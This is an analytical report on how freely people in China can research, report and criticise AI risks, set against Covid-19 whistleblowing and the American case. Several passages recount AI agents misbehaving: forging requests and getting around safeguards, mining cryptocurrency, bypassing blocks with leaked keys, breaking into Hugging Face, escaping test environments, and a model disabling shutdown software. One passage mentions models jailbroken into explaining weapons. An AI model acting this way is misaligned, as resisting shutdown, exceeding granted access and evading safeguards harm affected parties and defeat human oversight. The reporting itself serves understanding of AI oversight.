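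Researchers can also study misuse by criminals and terrorists. They have published work on safer AI models for designing proteins, and a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lack adequate safeguards against hacking. Shanghai AI Lab left biology and chemistry out of its 2026 edition, but this is poor evidence of censorship because detailed results could help someone make a weapon, and a laboratory in any country might keep them private.

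Researchers in China can study some kinds of AI bias. The national standard for chatbots covers discrimination, so developers need ways to measure it. Huang Yufei and Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University published more than 100,000 test questions on stereotypes in Chinese society in *CBBQ* (2023). A study of whether police software treats Uyghurs unfairly would be far more dangerous to publish.

People in China can build surveillance technology more freely than they can criticise it. In 2018 researchers at a university in Dalian and their co-authors published a paper on using computers to distinguish Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. Critics have some freedom to object to private companies or local managers. In 2020 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, opposed face recognition at the entrance to her housing estate, and the managers agreed to let residents enter in other ways. But when she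 criticised a government plan for a national internet ID in 2024, Weibo removed her post and suspended her account.

The use of AI to concentrate power in the state seems to be the subject most closed to researchers. Tse and colleagues list spreading power as a benefit of open-weight models, but they mean spreading it beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. No well-known Chinese safety paper discusses whether AI could let the party rule without needing citizens' cooperation.

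The lack of papers on the danger of state power suggests censorship but does not prove it. Technical researchers in other countries rarely test for this danger either, and the Western reports that Clark compared with the Shanghai report focus on similar risks. Chinese scholars may also discuss it in private, or in wording too cautious for outsiders to recognise. Still, the party punishes criticism of its power in other fields, so censorship is a more likely explanation here than it would be for a lack of papers on biology.

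### Why the field started late

In 2023 a Chinese user of the forum LessWrong wrote that they saw almost no AI safety field in China. They knew of one significant group, Concordia AI, which was only trying to recruit people into the field, and one technical team, whose founder funded it himself. People had been trying to build the field for more than five years, and the user expected the next five to go no better unless something changed.

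That forecast soon looked too pessimistic. Nearly 15 safety papers appeared each month in the half-year to May 2024, and Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 groups behind many of them. The two assessments aren't directly comparable, because the LessWrong user was looking for people who shared the concerns of Western alignment researchers and so overlooked work such as Huang's 2021 paper. Concordia counted a wider range of research and wants the field to grow. But it also found that the research had become substantially better and more relevant.

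Direct censorship explains little of the field's early weakness. Huang wrote about superhuman machines in 2015 without any known punishment, and the field grew after 2023 although the party hadn't relaxed its political controls.

Lack of interest explains more. Before ChatGPT, few people anywhere expected powerful AI soon, and Chinese companies had no leading language models to test. Even in 2024, few of the students thought AI could threaten humanity. But some people were curious about AI safety. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had given a Chinese magazine an interview on the subject that drew more than 100,000 views.

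Lack of money was probably the biggest obstacle. The LessWrong user's colleagues found AI risk interesting and said they would consider moving to a company that paid well for such work, but almost nobody was hiring. The user thought that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would achieve more than ten foreigners giving talks in Beijing. A year later, Corvino and Li found that the state had still not invested heavily in safety research, for example through its main science foundation.

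Political control may have worsened the shortage of money. In the United States and Britain, private donors supported safety research long before governments took an interest. Since 2017, foreign charities that want an office in China have had to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police, which makes it harder to fund a small research group there. The LessWrong user also wrote that China penalises "weird ideas" much more harshly than the United States does. That resembles the caution Yao Shunyu described among Chinese AI researchers. Neither of them blamed censorship.

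Official approval made AI safety a less unusual research topic. China signed an international declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and in July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Researchers at state-backed laboratories could then present their work as a national priority, though they would have few other employers if the leadership lost interest.

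## Can people outside the state warn, criticise or refuse?

Safety research prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and some dangers never reach a researcher because they arise inside a company during training or everyday use. Staff therefore have to be able to report what they see, and outsiders to examine what went wrong. Newspapers and courts can also put pressure on companies and officials who would rather do nothing. China has some of all these checks on AI, but most official channels send reports to the state, and people have little protection if they warn the public instead.

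### The early warnings about Covid-19

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic is the best-documented example of what happens to a warning under party control. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private WeChat group that seven people from a seafood market had SARS. On 1 January the city's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and state television repeated the announcement. On 3 January police made Li sign a reprimand for making "false" statements that they said had disturbed public order.

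Li was slightly wrong, because the patients had a new virus related to SARS. Early warnings are often partly wrong, so a rule against false statements can deter the most useful ones. An engineer who thinks an AI model has tried to copy itself may also be mistaken.

China already had a reporting system that should have made Li's message unnecessary. After officials hid the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online network through which hospitals could report infections directly to the national disease control centre. But hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the network. The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and closed off Wuhan three days later.

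The official view of Li then changed. On 28 January China's highest court published an article saying it might have been a good thing if people had believed the "rumour" and taken precautions. Li died of Covid-19 on 7 February, and the public reaction was so angry that Beijing sent investigators. On 19 March Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family, and in April the provincial government named him a martyr. Yet in March censors deleted a magazine interview with Ai Fen, the doctor whose laboratory report had prompted Li's message.

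The state kept much tighter control over research on where the virus came from. In April 2020 CNN found notices on two Chinese universities' websites requiring papers on its origin to be approved by the university's academic committee, the education ministry and a task force under the State Council before they were sent to a journal. The universities soon removed the notices. The central government sided with Li against the local police, but it didn't let scientists publish freely on a question whose answer could make China responsible for the pandemic.

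### Why AI might be different

Officials in Wuhan wanted to avoid bad news, but China's AI regulators have asked for it. In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator (the CAC), said that cases of models escaping their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", Baptista and Chen report in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

Developers have their own reasons to find faults, since an agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Baptista and Chen describe two cases that Chinese developers disclosed themselves. DeepSeek said that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. The team behind ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that the agent had connected to an outside computer and used company resources to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. There is no sign that the authorities punished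 either team.

Both teams could present what they reported as engineering problems they had found and dealt with. A company has less reason to publish an incident that harmed its customers or embarrassed a ministry, and few people may have witnessed it. Doctors across Wuhan saw the patients, but perhaps only five engineers would know that an agent had left its test environment. Baptista and Chen reviewed more than 200 documents and found no case of an agent powered by a Chinese model escaping to the wider internet on its own. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told them that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported".

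The Covid-19 case suggests that scientists would need permission to publish on AI questions as sensitive as the virus's origin, such as whether a government AI system had caused a disaster or a Chinese AI agent had attacked a foreign country.

### Official channels for warnings

In September 2019 the State Council told government departments to set up whistleblower systems, with large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. This guidance to officials didn't give employees a right they could enforce in court. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report threats to network security, and the 2023 measures on generative AI let users report services that break the rules. The CAC's 2025 safety framework also recommends complaint channels, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

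No employee of a Chinese AI company is widely known to have used any of these channels to report a dangerous model. Someone may have done so in confidence, but employees deciding whether to speak can't learn from a case they don't know about. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a government-organised conference in November 2025 that technology firms should act as whistleblowers, according to Storyboard18's *DeepSeek researcher warns AI could erase all human jobs within a decade*. He meant that companies should warn the public and governments about AI, not that staff should report their employers.

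Companies have a clearer duty to report incidents. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, most network operators must tell the provincial office of the CAC about a cybersecurity incident within four hours. An event counts only if it harms networks, information systems, or their data or applications, and has negative effects on the nation, society or the economy, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). An AI agent that broke into another company's servers would probably count, but one that lied to its testers probably wouldn't, because it would have damaged nothing.

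Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report smaller incidents. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) says companies must report only incidents above a threshold, such as those affecting the personal information of more than a million citizens. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says the deadline covers every incident that meets the definition. Either way, companies report to the regulator, so it may know about a dangerous fault that outside researchers never hear of.

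Since September 2021 China has also forbidden anyone to give a foreign organisation details of an unpublished security flaw in a network product, unless that organisation makes the product. Officials could argue that an AI model is a network product. In that case, a Chinese tester who found a severe flaw in a Chinese model couldn't privately warn Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Outsiders who look for faults

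Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 safety evaluations on a DeepSeek model in October 2026. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls the report unusual for a Chinese group. Fangcun describes itself as independent and says it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so its report is better evidence of independent research than those from state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

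Moonshot began a review after researchers abroad got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*.

Outsiders also revealed the first incident with "rogue" agents that a major Chinese company acknowledged. On 14 October 2026 the group Swarmchasers reported that agents on servers it linked to Tencent's cloud had made 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. When Amap blocked their ordinary requests, the agents went through other websites and used access keys they had found in published code. Most attempts failed. Tencent confirmed the behaviour two days later, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). Tencent said it had been evaluating other developers' models, had found no deliberate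 targeting, and was tightening its controls.

Most of the Swarmchasers had met at a hackathon in San Francisco, according to Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*. The agents had been trying to find out things like which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. Tencent replied quickly on X, which China blocks, so it was probably more worried about its reputation abroad than at home. Its reply shows that foreign publicity can make a Chinese company explain itself. But the Swarmchasers could see only the traffic that left Tencent's servers, and no Chinese developer is known to have let independent investigators read its internal records of an incident. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies either, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

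Chinese courts can help people who object to a private company's technology. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had required season-ticket holders to use face recognition. The court awarded him about 1,000 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data. A similar suit against the police would go before judges who answer to the party. Chinese newspapers also expose companies' failings, but their editors can't safely pursue a story that leads to the central government.

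### How free are American critics?

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count of signatures equal to 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

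The petition is a weak test of whether staff can defy their employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But some signatories went much further than their employers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development.

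Other American staff have criticised their companies or their government more directly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and its rivals were taking enormous risks, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes employees protesting against the US Department of War pressing AI companies to give up some of their ethical limits. Anthropic had already rejected the arrangement the officials wanted.

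American companies can still deter employees from criticising them. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Until May of that year, OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had earned. It gave up the practice after journalists reported it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

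Outside investigators also depend on the companies. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total;
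- OpenAI decided which dates they could study and excluded its own investigation process;
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report;
- METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR got a lot in return, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them more complete data after they had pointed out gaps. METR says the report notes any other removals by the company that were important to its conclusions. But METR admits that its decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and training data.

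Unlike American air-crash investigators, who can legally demand evidence from an airline, METR could only accept what OpenAI offered. American AI companies therefore control access to their secrets much as Chinese ones do. But people outside the companies are much freer in the United States than in China. METR's critics could publicly attack the terms it had accepted, and a journalist could ask officials why they hadn't imposed better ones.

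### Why have Chinese staff not protested?

China seems to have had no counterpart to Coxon's departure and no petition by AI staff about safety. None of the prominent signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" that thezvi names works for a Chinese company, though Chinese employees had little reason to petition the US government. The closest Chinese documents are company promises, such as the safety commitments that 17 firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. A state-linked industry alliance drew up those commitments.

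The silence may have reasons other than fear. Many people in Chinese AI think a slowdown would simply preserve America's lead. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote that Anthropic reaching AGI first would be like Hitler getting nuclear weapons before the Allies. Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for restraint, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese systems may not yet be advanced enough to cause incidents like those in the United States. Liu's post shows that an engineer can speak bluntly in public, but he was criticising American companies.

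Chinese programmers have organised against their employers before. In March 2019 anonymous programmers started a GitHub page called 996.ICU to protest against working 9am to 9pm, six days a week. More than 200,000 users marked it as a favourite, and several Chinese companies blocked it in their web browsers. In 2021 China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. The programmers could appeal to existing labour law and did not need new limits on the state. But staff who objected to a contract with the police would have a much weaker legal case, and organising colleagues could itself get them into trouble.

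Refusing the state is even harder. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. An engineer can quietly change jobs, but no leading Chinese AI company has publicly turned down the security services the way Anthropic turned down the US Department of War.

### Would a state that can order a halt need critics?

Some people might reply that China needs fewer critics because its government can stop a dangerous project. American staff had to ask for tools to slow AI down, partly because each company fears losing to the others. Beijing can stop all its companies at once. In November 2020, regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. When the commerce ministry proposed its AI export controls in October 2026, it made companies register such exports immediately,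 according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

This is a real advantage if officials know about the danger. The chance that a country stops a dangerous system in time is roughly

P(stop) = d × r × a

where d is the chance that somebody notices the danger, r is the chance that the news then reaches someone with the power to act, and a is the chance that this person acts. Suppose d is 0.8 in two countries. In the first, officials almost always act but seldom hear the truth, so a is 0.9 and r is 0.3. In the second, news travels well but nobody has clear authority, so r is 0.7 and a is 0.4. Both countries stop the system about 22 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how poor information can cancel out the advantage of strong powers.

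The leadership can also learn about problems privately. AI developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably tell them about a model with dangerous abilities before releasing it, according to a contributor to ChinaTalk. That could work well for a fault in a private company's model, since the developer would fear punishment for hiding it, but it would work less well if the leadership itself had ordered the system.

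A powerful state can also keep the wrong policy for too long. In July 2021 Zhang Wenhong, a leading infectious disease doctor in Shanghai, wrote that the world would have to learn to live with Covid-19. Nationalists attacked him online, and his university investigated his old doctoral thesis before clearing him. Closing cities had saved many lives in 2020, but the government kept trying to eliminate the virus until December 2022, when it abruptly gave up after protests in several cities. Many elderly people still lacked booster doses.

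Beijing has so far shown no sign of wanting to slow AI down, as Hajdari (2026) reported when the American petition appeared, so someone would have to persuade it that its present policy is wrong. Foreign testers can help make that case as long as Chinese companies publish their models. But regulators have considered withholding the most advanced models from users abroad. If they did, only people inside China could examine them.
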